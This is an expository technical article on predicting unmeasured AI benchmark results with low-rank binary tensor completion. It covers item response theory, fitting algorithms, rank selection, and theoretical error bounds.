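# Predicting unmeasured AI capabilities from sparse pass/fail results: low-rank binary tensor completion and its limits on benchmark data

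## The grid of results and what it means to fill an empty cell

Low-rank binary tensor completion is a statistical method for estimating the missing entries of a table of yes/no outcomes from the entries that are present. A tensor is a table with any number of dimensions, and a matrix is a tensor with two. The problem is most familiar from recommender systems, which use whether a customer liked each of the few films they watched to predict whether they would like the rest. Researchers in psychometrics, the study of how to measure people's abilities with tests, have long worked on a closely related problem.

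An evaluator gives an AI model a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, and records each attempt in a table as a pass or a fail. Attempts cost money, so nobody runs every model on every task under every prompt, and most of the table stays empty. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined a public store of results on 165 models and 36 benchmarks. Only 15% of the model–benchmark pairs had any results, and 59% of model pairs had no benchmark in common.

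The small, invented grid below has four models, five items (single questions or tasks, from easy to hard) and two prompt settings. A prompt setting is the combination of wording, examples, tools, reasoning effort and sampling choices used when a model attempts an item. Each combination of model, item and prompt setting is a cell, and a dash marks a cell that nobody has run.

| Model and prompt | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
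|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short prompt | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| A, worked examples | pass | pass | – | pass | pass |
| B, short prompt | pass | pass | – | fail | fail |
| B, worked examples | pass | pass | pass | – | – |
| C, short prompt | pass | pass | fail | – | fail |
| C, worked examples | – | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| D, short prompt | pass | fail | fail | fail | – |
| D, worked examples | pass | – | fail | fail | fail |

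Eight of the 40 cells are empty. One is for model B on item 3 with the short prompt. Model A, which is stronger on the filled cells, passed there, and model C, which is weaker, failed. B itself passed the item when it had worked examples. A pass seems the better guess, but only if we assume that models and items differ in a few regular ways. Without some such assumption, the missing entries can take any values, as *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021), a review of the psychometric models, points out.

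### One run and the probability behind it

A "pass" in the grid records one run, and the same model may fail the same problem on a second run. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems under two prompts, five times each, for a total of 15,840 runs. Under the more detailed prompt, models got the same result all five times on an average of 79.7% of problems. On the other fifth, results varied between runs, so a single run could have recorded either a pass or a fail.

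The share of results that change between runs depends heavily on the task. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of whether models can operate particle-physics software, 82.5% of model–task pairs kept the same result over five runs. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), which uses questions about a geochemistry simulator, one GPT-5.1 setup flipped between right and wrong on 59% of the items over four runs. Results can still change when the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, is set to zero. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, 113 of 980 tasks changed result between two runs at temperature zero. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) attributes such variation to floating-point precision, parallel hardware and the way servers batch requests. One software-repair agent in that paper, sampled at its usual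 temperature, solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so five attempts would give both passes and failures on about 37% of tasks.

Each cell has a stable pass probability, the chance that the model passes the item on a single run. If B's pass probability on item 3 is 0.73, an evaluator who knew this would predict a pass and still be wrong 27% of the time. No method can predict single outcomes for that cell more accurately, however much data it uses.

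Older test theory needed a thought experiment to define the same quantity for people. Chen and colleagues describe a person's "true score" as their average over endless repeats of a test, imagining that they forget the questions each time. Language models nearly meet this condition, because a fresh run starts with no memory of the previous one. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses this property and records, for each cell, the number of passes in repeated trials. If the trials are independent, that count contains all the information from them about the pass probability.

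### Log-odds and the link function

Adding effects directly to probabilities can give impossible results. If worked examples raise a model's pass probability from 50% to 73% on one item, adding the same 23 percentage points on an item where it starts at 95% would give 118%. Statisticians therefore use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the pass probability to the failure probability. A pass probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, 88% has 2, 95% has 3 and 98% has 4. Probabilities below 50% have the matching negative values, so 27% has log-odds of −1. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and an increase of 1 raises the pass probability by 23 percentage points from 50% but by only about three from 95%.

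The link function is the increasing curve that turns such a latent value back into a pass probability. In the logistic model it is f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). *Learning from Binary Multiway Data* (Wang and Li, 2018), whose model is the core of the binary tensor theory, allows other curves too. It also shows that using a link function is equivalent to adding random noise to the latent value and recording a pass if the sum is zero or more. Logistic noise gives the logistic curve, and Gaussian noise gives the similar "probit" curve.

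The noise level, σ, is the spread of the disturbance. With logistic noise, a latent value of 2 means an 88% chance of passing when σ is 1, but only 62% when σ is 4. Doubling both the latent values and σ leaves every probability unchanged, because the probabilities depend only on their ratio. The signal-to-noise ratio is the largest latent value divided by σ. The latent values are log-odds when they are scaled so that σ equals 1.

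### Rank, by example

The simplest regularity anyone could assume is the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. Each model m has one ability a_m, each item i has one difficulty b_i, and the log-odds of a pass are a_m − b_i. Give the four models abilities of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the five items difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The log-odds under the short prompt are then:

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
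|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Any two rows differ by the same amount in every column, and this is what fills a blank. Model A drops by one from item 2 to item 3, so B must drop by one as well, from 2 to 1, which gives the pass probability of 73%. (Real evaluators never see the log-odds. They estimate them from many passes and fails at once.)

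In a multiplicative pattern, each entry is one number for its row times one number for its column. The rank of a table is the smallest number of such patterns that add up to it. The Rasch table is the sum of two, ability times 1 and 1 times negative difficulty, so its rank is at most two however many models and items it includes. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses this fact to connect test theory with matrix completion.

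A common extension gives each item its own multiplier on ability, so that some items separate strong from weak models more sharply. The rank is still at most two, and, as *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes, the models keep the same order on every item. This is a strong assumption for AI models, since a model tuned for code may beat a generally stronger one on coding items and lose to it everywhere else.

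Suppose items 2 and 4 involve code, and B and D have a coding skill that adds 2 to their log-odds on those items. B's row becomes 3, 4, 1, 2, −1 and D's becomes 1, 2, −1, 0, −3. B now has higher log-odds than A on items 2 and 4 and lower log-odds on the other three. This adds a third pattern to the table, coding skill times coding content, and raises its rank to three. Copying A's drop from item 3 to item 4 no longer works, because it gives B log-odds of 0 on item 4 (a 50% chance) instead of the true value of 2 (88%). In general, K skills plus a difficulty for each item give a rank of at most K + 1.

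Some sensible models of test results don't fit this form. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions* represents models and items as points in a shared space and includes the distances between them in the log-odds, but a table of distances need not have low rank. Multiple-choice items are also difficult to fit because guessing sets a minimum pass probability, which one version of the model in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) includes. If the minimum is 25%, a model whose latent value is −3 passes about 29% of the time instead of 5%. The latent values can still have low rank, but the link function then varies from item to item and, unlike Wang and Li's, doesn't treat passing and failing symmetrically.

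### Adding the prompt setting

With prompt settings as a third dimension, each pattern becomes a product of three numbers, one for the model, one for the item and one for the prompt setting. Wang and Li write the latent tensor as a sum of R such products:

latent value of (m, i, p) = u_m1 · v_i1 · w_p1 + … + u_mR · v_iR · w_pR

The rank is the smallest R for which the grid of latent values can be written as a sum of R rank-one grids. In a rank-one grid, a model number of 2, an item number of 0.5 and a prompt number of 1 multiply to give a latent value of 1. Raising the prompt number to 1.5 raises the latent value to 1.5 and the pass probability from 73% to 82%.

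The case closest to the Rasch model adds three effects. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) fitted this form to a real three-way grid in which one model writes out an expression and another reconstructs it. The log-odds of success are the writer's clarity plus the reader's skill minus the expression's difficulty, up to a constant. The resulting tensor of log-odds has rank at most three. Adding effects in this way rules out interactions between them. If the third dimension were the prompt, for example, worked examples would have to raise the log-odds by the same amount for every model on every item. Using products relaxes this restriction, since a pattern can have positive numbers for some models and negative numbers for others. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), where the third dimension is the language of the question, partly relaxes it by giving each model a separate ability in each language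 while keeping each item's difficulty the same across languages.

Assuming low rank helps because it leaves few unknowns to estimate. By Wang and Li's count, a rank-three tensor of 100 models, 1,000 items and five prompt settings has 500,000 cells but only 3,309 free parameters.

### Four prediction problems

How hard a blank cell is to fill depends on which other cells are blank. The easiest case is an isolated blank, such as model B on item 3, where the model has results on similar items and similar models have results on the same item.

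Often a whole block is missing instead, because a model has never attempted any item of a benchmark. This would hardly matter under the Rasch model, where one ability covers everything, but it can matter a great deal when there are two skills. If B's blanks were items 2 and 4, its entire record on code, its log-odds there could be 2 and 0 or 4 and 2, and its other results would look the same either way. Those results would help fill the blanks only if coding skill tended to vary with something they reveal. Helm and colleagues therefore treat prediction for a model with some responses on a benchmark and prediction for a model with none as separate tasks. For the second task, earlier methods work from a score matrix, a coarser table with one average score per model and benchmark.

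Blocks of results also need something to link them before they can be compared. *Statistical Inference for Noisy Incomplete Binary Matrix* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the Rasch model to compare students who took different forms of a college admission test, which works because the forms share some items. Without shared items, the comparison would be impossible, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty on one form would leave all the observed log-odds unchanged but shift the log-odds between one form's students and the other form's items by 5.

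A new model with only a few results is even harder to predict. If results from earlier models have already given good estimates of the item parameters, a Rasch analysis needs only one more number, the new model's ability, and a two-skill analysis needs two. But each result is a single noisy bit. If the model passes all three items it attempts, an ability of 3 fits well and an ability of 30 fits even better, so the data alone set no upper limit. The same problem arises for a new item that only a few models have attempted.

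The method cannot make predictions for a model or item with no results at all. The numbers that describe it affect no filled cell, so any values for them fit the grid equally well. *Low-Rank Matrix Recovery from Row-and-Column Affine Measurements* (2015) makes the point for the most favourable case, a rank-one matrix without noise in which every row but one is known. The last row must be a multiple of the others, but the known rows don't determine which multiple. An evaluator can fall back on the average of the other models, but this wrongly treats a new frontier model as typical of the group.

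A better prediction requires information from outside the grid. For items, the obvious source is their text. Test developers normally measure a new question's difficulty by including it unscored in a live exam. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) surveys attempts to predict difficulty from the wording instead. Such attempts have had limited success on medical exam questions, according to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026).

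### What the theory assumes

The guarantees for filling cells rest on four assumptions. The most important is low rank, but it is not enough on its own. *1-Bit Matrix Completion* (Davenport, Plan and colleagues, 2012) shows this with a matrix that is zero everywhere except in one entry. Its rank is one, but the only way to detect the nonzero entry is to observe it.

The second assumption is therefore that no latent value exceeds some limit α, called the signal bound, in absolute value. If the latent values are log-odds and α = 4, every pass probability lies between 1.8% and 98.2%. An item that no current model could ever pass has log-odds of minus infinity and falls outside any bound. Such extremes are a practical worry because the pass probabilities that Zhou and colleagues fitted to their programming problems cluster near 0 and 1.

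The third assumption is conditional independence, known in psychometrics as local independence. It means that once the latent values are known, the outcome in one cell gives no further information about the outcome in another. Results on two items can still be correlated across models, because strong models pass both and weak models fail both, but the latent values must account for all of that correlation. Two questions about the same passage would violate the assumption if a model that misreads the passage fails both. So would a provider that returns a stored answer instead of running the model again.

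The last assumption is about the observation pattern, or which cells someone ran and why. Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, assume the observed entries are drawn uniformly at random, and Davenport and colleagues assume each cell is observed independently with the same probability. Wang and Li's main error bound is for a grid with no empty cells. Chen and colleagues' work on linking tests allows far more irregular patterns, but only for the Rasch model, and it still requires that the outcomes not depend on which cells are missing.

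Statisticians distinguish three ways for data to go missing. Cells are missing completely at random if which ones are empty is unrelated to the models, the items or the results, as when an evaluator chooses cells by lottery. They are missing at random if which ones are empty depends only on recorded information. For example, a lab might run an expensive benchmark only on models whose recorded score on a cheap one exceeds 80%. Cells are missing not at random if, even given everything on record, whether a cell is empty depends on the result it would have shown.

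If a developer publishes every pass but only half of the fails, the unpublished results are missing not at random. When the true pass probability is 50%, two thirds of the published results are passes. This selective publishing raises the log-odds of a pass by about 0.69 whatever the true probability, so a table of pass probabilities that follows the Rasch model still follows it, but with every entry too high.

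## How a low-rank model is fitted to pass/fail outcomes

To predict model B's missing result on item 3, an evaluator must estimate the log-odds behind the recorded passes and fails. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which selects the low-rank latent tensor that makes the recorded results most probable.

If outcomes are conditionally independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the single results. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

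log-likelihood = sum over filled cells of [ y · log f(θ) + (1 − y) · log(1 − f(θ)) ]

Here y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, θ is the cell's latent value and f is the link function. Only one of the two terms counts in any cell, because the other is multiplied by zero. Where the latent value is 1, a pass adds log 0.73, or −0.31, and a fail adds log 0.27, or −1.31. A fail where the latent value is 4 adds about −4, so confident wrong predictions lower the total the most. A cell that the evaluator ran five times adds five values to the total, one for each run.

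Empty cells add nothing to the sum, and if each observed cell were fitted separately, the best latent value for a pass would be plus infinity. Limiting the rank makes the cells' latent values depend on one another.

### Why 0 and 1 are not ordinary numbers

It would be simpler to treat the results as ordinary numbers and look for the low-rank table with the smallest squared error. Wang and Li point out two faults in this approach, and a grid of two models and two items is enough to show both. Suppose the only fail is the second model's, on the second item. With passes coded as 1, the closest rank-one table is:

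| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.17 | 0.72 |
| Model 2 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

Suppose two models each attempt two items, and the only failure is the second model's on the second item. If passes are coded as 1 and failures as 0, the best rank-one least-squares fit gives the second model a 45% chance of passing the second item. It also gives the first model a value of 1.17 on the first item, which can't be a probability. If failures are coded as 1 and passes as 0 instead, the grid contains a single 1 and already has rank one. The fit is then exact and gives the second model no chance of passing the second item, although the results and the rank of the fit are the same.

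The logistic and probit links avoid both faults. Their values always lie between 0 and 1. Since f(−x) = 1 − f(x), swapping the codes for pass and fail only reverses the sign of every latent value, which does not change the rank.

### Three ways to keep the rank low

Any matrix can be written as a sum of orthogonal patterns, in each of which every entry is a row value times a column value. Each pattern has a strength, called its singular value, and the matrix's rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Limiting the rank directly makes the best fit hard to find, because the matrices of rank r or less don't form a convex set. For example, the average of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two. A solver that increases the likelihood step by step can therefore stop at a local maximum.

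Davenport and colleagues instead limit the sum of the singular values, called the nuclear norm or trace norm. For a grid of d₁ models and d₂ items, the sum may not exceed α√(r·d₁·d₂). Every matrix of rank r with entries within the signal bound α meets this limit, as do some higher-rank matrices whose singular values decrease gradually. The permitted set is convex and the logistic and probit log-likelihoods are concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. After each step to increase the likelihood, the solver returns to the permitted set by computing the singular values and lowering them all by the same amount, stopping at zero. This projection takes most of the computation. Enforcing the bound α on every entry as well requires a second iterative procedure inside each step, but in simulations the simpler version did almost as well over much of the range of noise levels.

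*A Max-Norm Constrained Minimization Approach to 1-Bit Matrix Completion* (Cai and Zhou, 2013) uses the max-norm as its constraint. If each model and each item has a vector of numbers, and the latent value is the product of the two vectors, then the nuclear norm limits the total size of the vectors, while the max-norm limits the longest model vector and the longest item vector. The method is meant for uneven data, such as film ratings where some users rate far more films than others, because the plain nuclear norm can do badly on such data. The problem is again convex, but Cai and Zhou warn that general convex solvers might not handle even hundreds of rows, so they adjust the vectors directly and shorten any that grow too long. This takes little computation, but the problem is no longer convex in the vectors, and local maxima that fall short of the best fit are ruled out only if the vectors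 have enough entries. They therefore start with few entries per vector and add one whenever doing so would improve the fit.

Bhaskar and Javanmard (2015), in *1-Bit Matrix Completion under Exact Low-Rank Constraint*, keep the exact limit on the rank, which makes the problem non-convex. They give each vector r + 1 entries, one more than the rank requires, so that they can check the solution. If the solver stops at a local optimum whose vectors do not need the extra entry, that optimum is also global. Otherwise, the check cannot show whether it is global.

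An exact rank limit extends easily to a third dimension by giving each prompt setting its own vector, as Wang and Li do. The other two constraints need either a flattened grid, with one column per item–prompt pair, or a new norm designed for tensors. *Exponential-Family Tensor Completion via Nonconvex Dual Total-Variation Regularization* (2026) lists several such norms but describes the work on one-bit tensors as very limited.

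### A test on film ratings

Davenport and colleagues tested the nuclear-norm method on MovieLens, a public set of 100,000 film ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. About 1,000 users rated about 1,700 films, so roughly 6% of the possible ratings are present. They reduced each rating to one bit, which records whether it was above or below the overall average of about 3.5. They then fitted the logistic model to 95,000 of these bits and predicted the other 5,000. For comparison, they applied a standard matrix-completion method to the original ratings.

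The one-bit method predicted 73% of the hidden bits correctly and the standard method 60%, although the standard method had more information. The one-bit method was more accurate at every rating level, from 89% against 75% for films rated 5 to 58% against 44% for films rated 3, which lie closest to the cut. Davenport and colleagues suggest that the standard method does worse because it must reproduce a 5 as exactly 5, when the viewer may like the film much more than the scale can show. They chose the settings of both methods by searching for the best performance and describe no separate data for that search, so both overall figures may be somewhat too high. The search is less likely to explain the gap between the methods, because the one-bit result depended little on the choice of α.

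Bhaskar and Javanmard repeated the test with all three constraints and with much less data. The table gives the share of hidden bits that each predicted correctly, averaged over 20 random splits:

| Ratings used for fitting | Exact rank | Nuclear norm | Max-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 72.3% | 72.4% | 71.5% |
| 10% | 60.4% | 58.5% | 58.4% |
| 5% | 53.7% | 49.2% | 50.3% |

The choice of constraint hardly matters when there is plenty of data. With only 5% of the ratings, or about five per user and three per film, the exact limit does best but is still not far above random guessing. These settings also came from a search for the best performance.

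### The alternating algorithm

Wang and Li's procedure replaces one hard problem with many small, easy ones. For a grid of models, items and prompt settings, the procedure works as follows.

1. Choose a rank R and a bound α. Give every model, item and prompt setting a row of R random numbers.
2. Hold the item and prompt numbers fixed. In each cell, multiplying them together gives R known predictors, and the model's own R numbers are the unknown coefficients. Estimate these by an ordinary logistic regression on the model's filled cells.
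3. Do the same for each item, with the models and prompts fixed, and then for each prompt setting.
4. Try mixtures of the old and new numbers, and keep the one with the highest likelihood among those whose latent values all stay within α. This is the line search.
5. Rescale. Doubling the model numbers in a pattern and halving its item numbers changes no latent value, so the procedure gives each pattern's model numbers and item numbers a total length of one and moves the scale into the prompt numbers.
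6. Repeat from step 2 until the likelihood has almost stopped rising. Then start again from other random numbers, and keep the best result.

For 100 models, 1,000 items and five prompt settings at rank three, each round consists of 1,105 regressions with three unknowns each, many of which can run in parallel. Each regression has a concave likelihood, but the problem as a whole does not, so the restarts are needed, and even they can't guarantee the best possible fit. In Wang and Li's simulations, the final likelihood was typically slightly higher than that of the true latent tensor, as it should be for a good maximum. The likelihood usually settled to within 3% in fewer than eight rounds, and a round took under three seconds for a 60 × 60 × 60 grid at rank ten.

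### One update by hand

Model B in the small grid has seven results, four with the short prompt and three with worked examples. To leave only one unknown, use the additive form, in which the log-odds are B's ability minus the item's difficulty plus an effect of the prompt. Suppose the current estimates put the five difficulties at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the effect of the short prompt at 0 and that of worked examples at 1. Start with an ability of 0 for B:

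| Cell | Log-odds | Pass probability | Result | Result minus probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1, short | 2 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Item 2, short | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Item 4, short | −1 | 0.27 | 0 | −0.27 |
| Item 5, short | −2 | 0.12 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Item 1, examples | 3 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Item 2, examples | 2 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Item 3, examples | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.27 |

The last column adds up to 0.44 because B passed five times, while an ability of 0 predicts 4.56 passes. The estimate must therefore rise. Newton's method, the usual way to update it, divides this surplus by the sum of p(1 − p) over the cells, where p is the pass probability, and adds the result to the current ability. The sum is 0.95, so the new ability is 0.46. A second step gives 0.48, where the predicted and actual numbers of passes match.

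For B's three missing results, the fitted model predicts a 62% chance of passing item 3 with the short prompt and, with worked examples, a 62% chance on item 4 and a 37% chance on item 5. The estimate of B's ability is some way from 1, the value used in the example's invented log-odds, but its standard error is about 1.1, and seven results are too few to make that much smaller.

An unrestricted rank-three fit would leave all three of B's numbers free. Because difficulty alone separates B's passes from its fails, the likelihood would keep rising as those numbers grew, and only the bound α would limit their size.

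### Item response theory is the same model

A psychometrician would recognise this calculation as the scoring of one test-taker on items of known difficulty. The Rasch model and its extensions, all of them low-rank tables of log-odds, are the main models of item response theory, the psychometric theory of how ability and item properties produce answers:

| Model | Log-odds for model m on item i | Rank at most |
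|---|---|---|
| One-parameter (Rasch) | a_m − b_i | 2 |
| Two-parameter | s_i · (a_m − b_i) | 2 |
| Multidimensional, K abilities | s_i1 · a_m1 + … + s_iK · a_mK − b_i | K + 1 |

The two-parameter formula s_i(a_m − b_i), where a_m is the model's ability, b_i is the item's difficulty and s_i is the item's multiplier on ability, expands to s_i·a_m − s_i·b_i. This is a sum of two multiplicative patterns, and in the second the model's number is always 1. A general rank-two fit differs only in letting that number vary from model to model. *Empirical Bayes 1-bit matrix completion* (Matsuda, 2026) makes the connection in its simplest form by leaving out the difficulties. The latent matrix is then the table of abilities times the table of item multipliers, and its rank is at most the number of abilities per model.

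Psychometrics mostly adds structure that a rank limit alone lacks, such as a separate difficulty for each item. Matsuda simulated grids of 1,000 rows and 100 columns with half the entries filled, first without and then with large differences in the columns' average pass rates. The error in the predicted probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, rose from 0.067 to 0.079 for the nuclear norm and from 0.075 to 0.107 for the max-norm. A version of Matsuda's method that estimates an average for each column had errors of 0.062 and 0.057. The simulation with large differences is more relevant to benchmarks, because their items range from trivial to nearly impossible.

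Psychometricians also commonly treat abilities as draws from a population, often a normal distribution, instead of as unrelated unknowns. This helps most when there are few results. For example, if a new model has passed every item it attempted, the likelihood alone sets no upper limit on its ability. If abilities are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a model that attempted and passed only items 1, 2 and 3 of the small grid has a most probable ability of about 0.6. Matsuda's method likewise treats each row of the latent matrix as a draw from a normal distribution. It estimates from the data how the columns vary together and averages its predictions over the values that remain plausible.

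Psychometricians also want to interpret the abilities, but a matrix fit doesn't guarantee that they can. Replacing "coding" and "reasoning" with two mixtures of them, and adjusting each item's numbers to match, leaves every latent value and prediction unchanged. Identifying a factor with a particular skill therefore requires a further rule, such as stating in advance which items need which skill. A third dimension helps because, as Wang and Li explain, the factors of a tensor are unique under much milder conditions than those of a matrix, apart from their order and scale.

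### Choosing the rank

Raising the rank never lowers the best achievable likelihood, so the likelihood can't choose the rank by itself. Wang and Li fit the model at several ranks and take the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 · log-likelihood + (number of free parameters) · log(number of cells)

In the grid of 100 models, 1,000 items and five prompt settings, each extra pattern adds 1,103 parameters, so it is worth including only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 7,200, or about 0.014 per cell. The formula behind this threshold counts every cell, which is appropriate for a full grid. If only 15% of the cells are filled and the evaluator counts only those, the required gain is about 0.083 per result, nearly six times as much. With a sparse grid, the evaluator may therefore select fewer patterns than the models really have.

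Wang and Li's simulations show a similar tendency in small grids. With 20 entries along each dimension and a true rank of ten, BIC chose an average rank of 8.7 at one noise level. With 60 entries, it chose ten every time. However, the search covered only ranks within five of the true one, and evaluators can't narrow their search this way because they don't know the true rank.

An evaluator can instead choose the rank with a held-out test, by hiding some known results and picking the rank that predicts them best. The nuclear norm requires a limit on the sum of singular values rather than an exact rank, and the evaluator can choose this limit in the same way. Matsuda's method requires no such choice, because the estimated variation between columns determines how many patterns matter. It works best when rows far outnumber columns, so in a benchmark grid the items should probably be the rows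 and the models the columns.

### Newer solvers

Most recent work is about fitting the same likelihood faster and more accurately. *A Majorization-Minimization Gauss-Newton Method for 1-Bit Matrix Completion* (2023) turns the fit into a series of ordinary matrix-completion problems and takes a single least-squares step on each. The paper reports that this method is typically at least ten times faster than earlier one-bit methods, with similar or better accuracy.

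Matsuda compared this solver with others on MovieLens, hiding half the ratings. The solver took 77 seconds and predicted 66.0% of the hidden binary ratings correctly, while the nuclear-norm method took 522 seconds and predicted 69.9%. The solver also gave zero probability to some outcomes that occurred, which makes the log-likelihood of the hidden ratings minus infinity. Matsuda's own method, with column averages included, took 146 seconds, predicted 67.7% correctly and had the best log-likelihood. An evaluator who needs probabilities, not just pass/fail guesses, has reason to prefer Matsuda's method.

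*A Structured Levenberg–Marquardt Method for Binary Tensor Completion* (Chen, Yan and Zheng, November 2026) presents a solver that updates all the factors together. It uses the curvature of the likelihood to choose each step, and takes a shorter step where the curvature is an unreliable guide. The method builds the latent tensor from three small three-way arrays instead of three tables, and adds a penalty on very large latent values, which keeps the fit finite.

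The new solver was tested on two datasets with 20% of the cells hidden. On a record of connections between brain regions in 212 people, it got 7.6% of the hidden cells wrong, against 7.8% for the best rival solver on the same type of tensor. A much simpler method got 8.1% wrong but took two seconds instead of 44. The gain was proportionally larger on a grid of who emailed whom at the energy company Enron, where the error rate fell from the rival's 0.31% to 0.12%. Only about 0.35% of those cells are positive, so predicting "no email" everywhere would have been wrong about 0.35% of the time, only slightly more often than the rival. The two closest rivals ran for exactly 100 iterations in every test, which suggests that they reached a cap, and some of the new solver's lead may be due to their stopping too soon.

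## How small the prediction error can be

A fitted low-rank model estimates a latent value for every cell. The usual measure of its accuracy is the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the estimated and true latent values over all cells, both filled and empty. Its square root, the root mean squared error, is in units of log-odds. An error of one unit changes a pass probability by at most 25 percentage points, so a root mean squared error of 0.4 in the log-odds means a root mean squared error of at most 0.1 in the pass probabilities. The outcome of a single run stays uncertain even when the error is zero.

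The error depends on the size of the grid, the rank, the number of results, the signal bound α and the noise level σ. The theorems put the effect of α and σ into a constant that grows steeply with the signal-to-noise ratio. For fixed α and σ, they give a rate, which is a formula for how fast the error shrinks as the grid grows and results accumulate.

### The best possible worst case

Sambasivan and Haupt (2015), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Noisy Matrix Completion Under Sparse Factor Models*, give a clear definition of the standard these theorems use. An estimator's risk for a given latent matrix is its mean squared error, averaged over the random choice of cells and the random outcomes. Its maximum risk is its risk for the least favourable matrix in some class, such as all matrices of rank three with entries between −4 and 4. The minimax risk is the smallest maximum risk that any estimator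 can achieve, however long it takes to compute:

minimax risk = min over estimators of [ max over latent matrices in the class of the mean squared error ]

Statisticians can rarely calculate the minimax error, which is the smallest worst-case error any estimator can achieve, so they bound it from above and below. For an upper bound, they show that one estimator's error stays below some level for every matrix in the class. For a lower bound, they show that every estimator has at least a certain error for some matrix in the class. If the two bounds shrink at the same rate, that is the minimax rate, and a better algorithm can reduce the worst-case error only by a constant factor.

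The simplest case is estimating the pass probability p of a single cell. If an evaluator runs the cell n times and uses the share of passes as the estimate, the mean squared error is p(1 − p)/n, which is at most 1/(4n). No estimator has a worst-case error that shrinks faster than 1/n. This rate is the number of unknowns, here one, divided by the number of results, and the best rates for low-rank grids have the same form with more unknowns.

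### Two rates for matrices

Davenport and colleagues proved the first accuracy guarantee of this kind for pass/fail matrices. Their class contains every matrix that meets their nuclear-norm limit, α√(r·d₁·d₂), and has entries within ±α, for d₁ models and d₂ items. Each cell has the same chance of being run, and n is the expected number of results. Once n is at least (d₁ + d₂)·log(d₁·d₂), the nuclear-norm fit has, with high probability,

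mean squared error ≤ constant · √( r(d₁ + d₂) / n )

The lower bound has the same form, with the larger of d₁ and d₂ in place of their sum, which changes it by at most a factor of two inside the root. It applies when r is at least 4 and small compared with the grid. It holds for any choice of n cells, so choosing cells more cleverly than at random can't improve the worst-case rate. That rate also wouldn't improve if the evaluator saw each latent value plus Gaussian noise instead of only a pass or a fail.

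Davenport and colleagues also bound the error in the pass probabilities, at the same rate. For this bound, they drop the limit on individual entries and keep only the limit on the singular values. This makes sense because log-odds of 8 and 12 are far apart but both mean a near-certain pass. Dropping the entry limit also suits benchmarks, where some items are trivial for every strong model.

Under the square-root rate, halving the mean squared error takes four times as many results. Klopp, Lafond and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Multinomial Matrix Completion*, proved a faster rate for matrices whose rank is at most r. Their estimator subtracts a multiple of the nuclear norm from the log-likelihood instead of setting a limit on it, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the rank. With high probability it has

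mean squared error ≤ constant · r · max(d₁, d₂) · log(d₁ + d₂) / n

The full bound has a second term, √(log(d₁ + d₂)/n), but ignoring constants, it is smaller than the first when there are no more results than cells. Klopp and colleagues' lower bound for the same class is of order r·max(d₁, d₂)/n, so the two bounds differ only by a logarithmic factor, and doubling the number of results now halves the error.

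*Low Rank Matrix Completion with Exponential Family Noise* (2015) extends this rate to other kinds of data, including the number of passes in a fixed number of runs. The lower bound is inversely proportional to the number of runs per cell. But part of the upper bound depends only on which cells were sampled, so more runs on the same cells don't reduce it.

Bhaskar and Javanmard, who limit the rank r directly, bounded the mean squared error at order r³/(p⁴·d) for a d × d grid with a share p of its cells filled. This bound shrinks as quickly with grid size as Klopp and colleagues' bound, but it is much larger for sparse data. With 15% of the cells filled, its factor of 1/p⁴ is about 2,000, while the 1/p in Klopp and colleagues' bound is about 7. Bhaskar and Javanmard attribute the difference to their proof rather than to the method, which did well in simulations with few results. In simulated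 grids with sides of 100, 200 and 400, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, matching the exact-rank rate.

### Why both rates can be optimal

The square-root lower bound applies to matrices with a limited nuclear norm, so it doesn't contradict the faster rate of Klopp and colleagues' estimator, which applies to matrices with an exact rank limit. Sambasivan and Haupt compare their own lower bound with Davenport and colleagues' and point out that error scales with the number of free parameters divided by n under the rank limit, and with the square root of that ratio under the nuclear-norm limit.

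The nuclear-norm class is larger because it allows more patterns if they are weaker. A matrix of rank 4r with entries up to α/2 meets the same limit as one of rank r with entries up to α. In general, the class includes matrices of rank k²·r with entries up to α/k, which have k² times as many unknowns, though each matters less.

Estimating zero everywhere gives a mean squared error of at most α²/k², while trying to learn the patterns gives an error of about k²·r(d₁ + d₂)/n, ignoring constants. The hardest matrices have the k at which these two expressions are equal. Both are then α√(r(d₁ + d₂)/n), which is the square-root rate.

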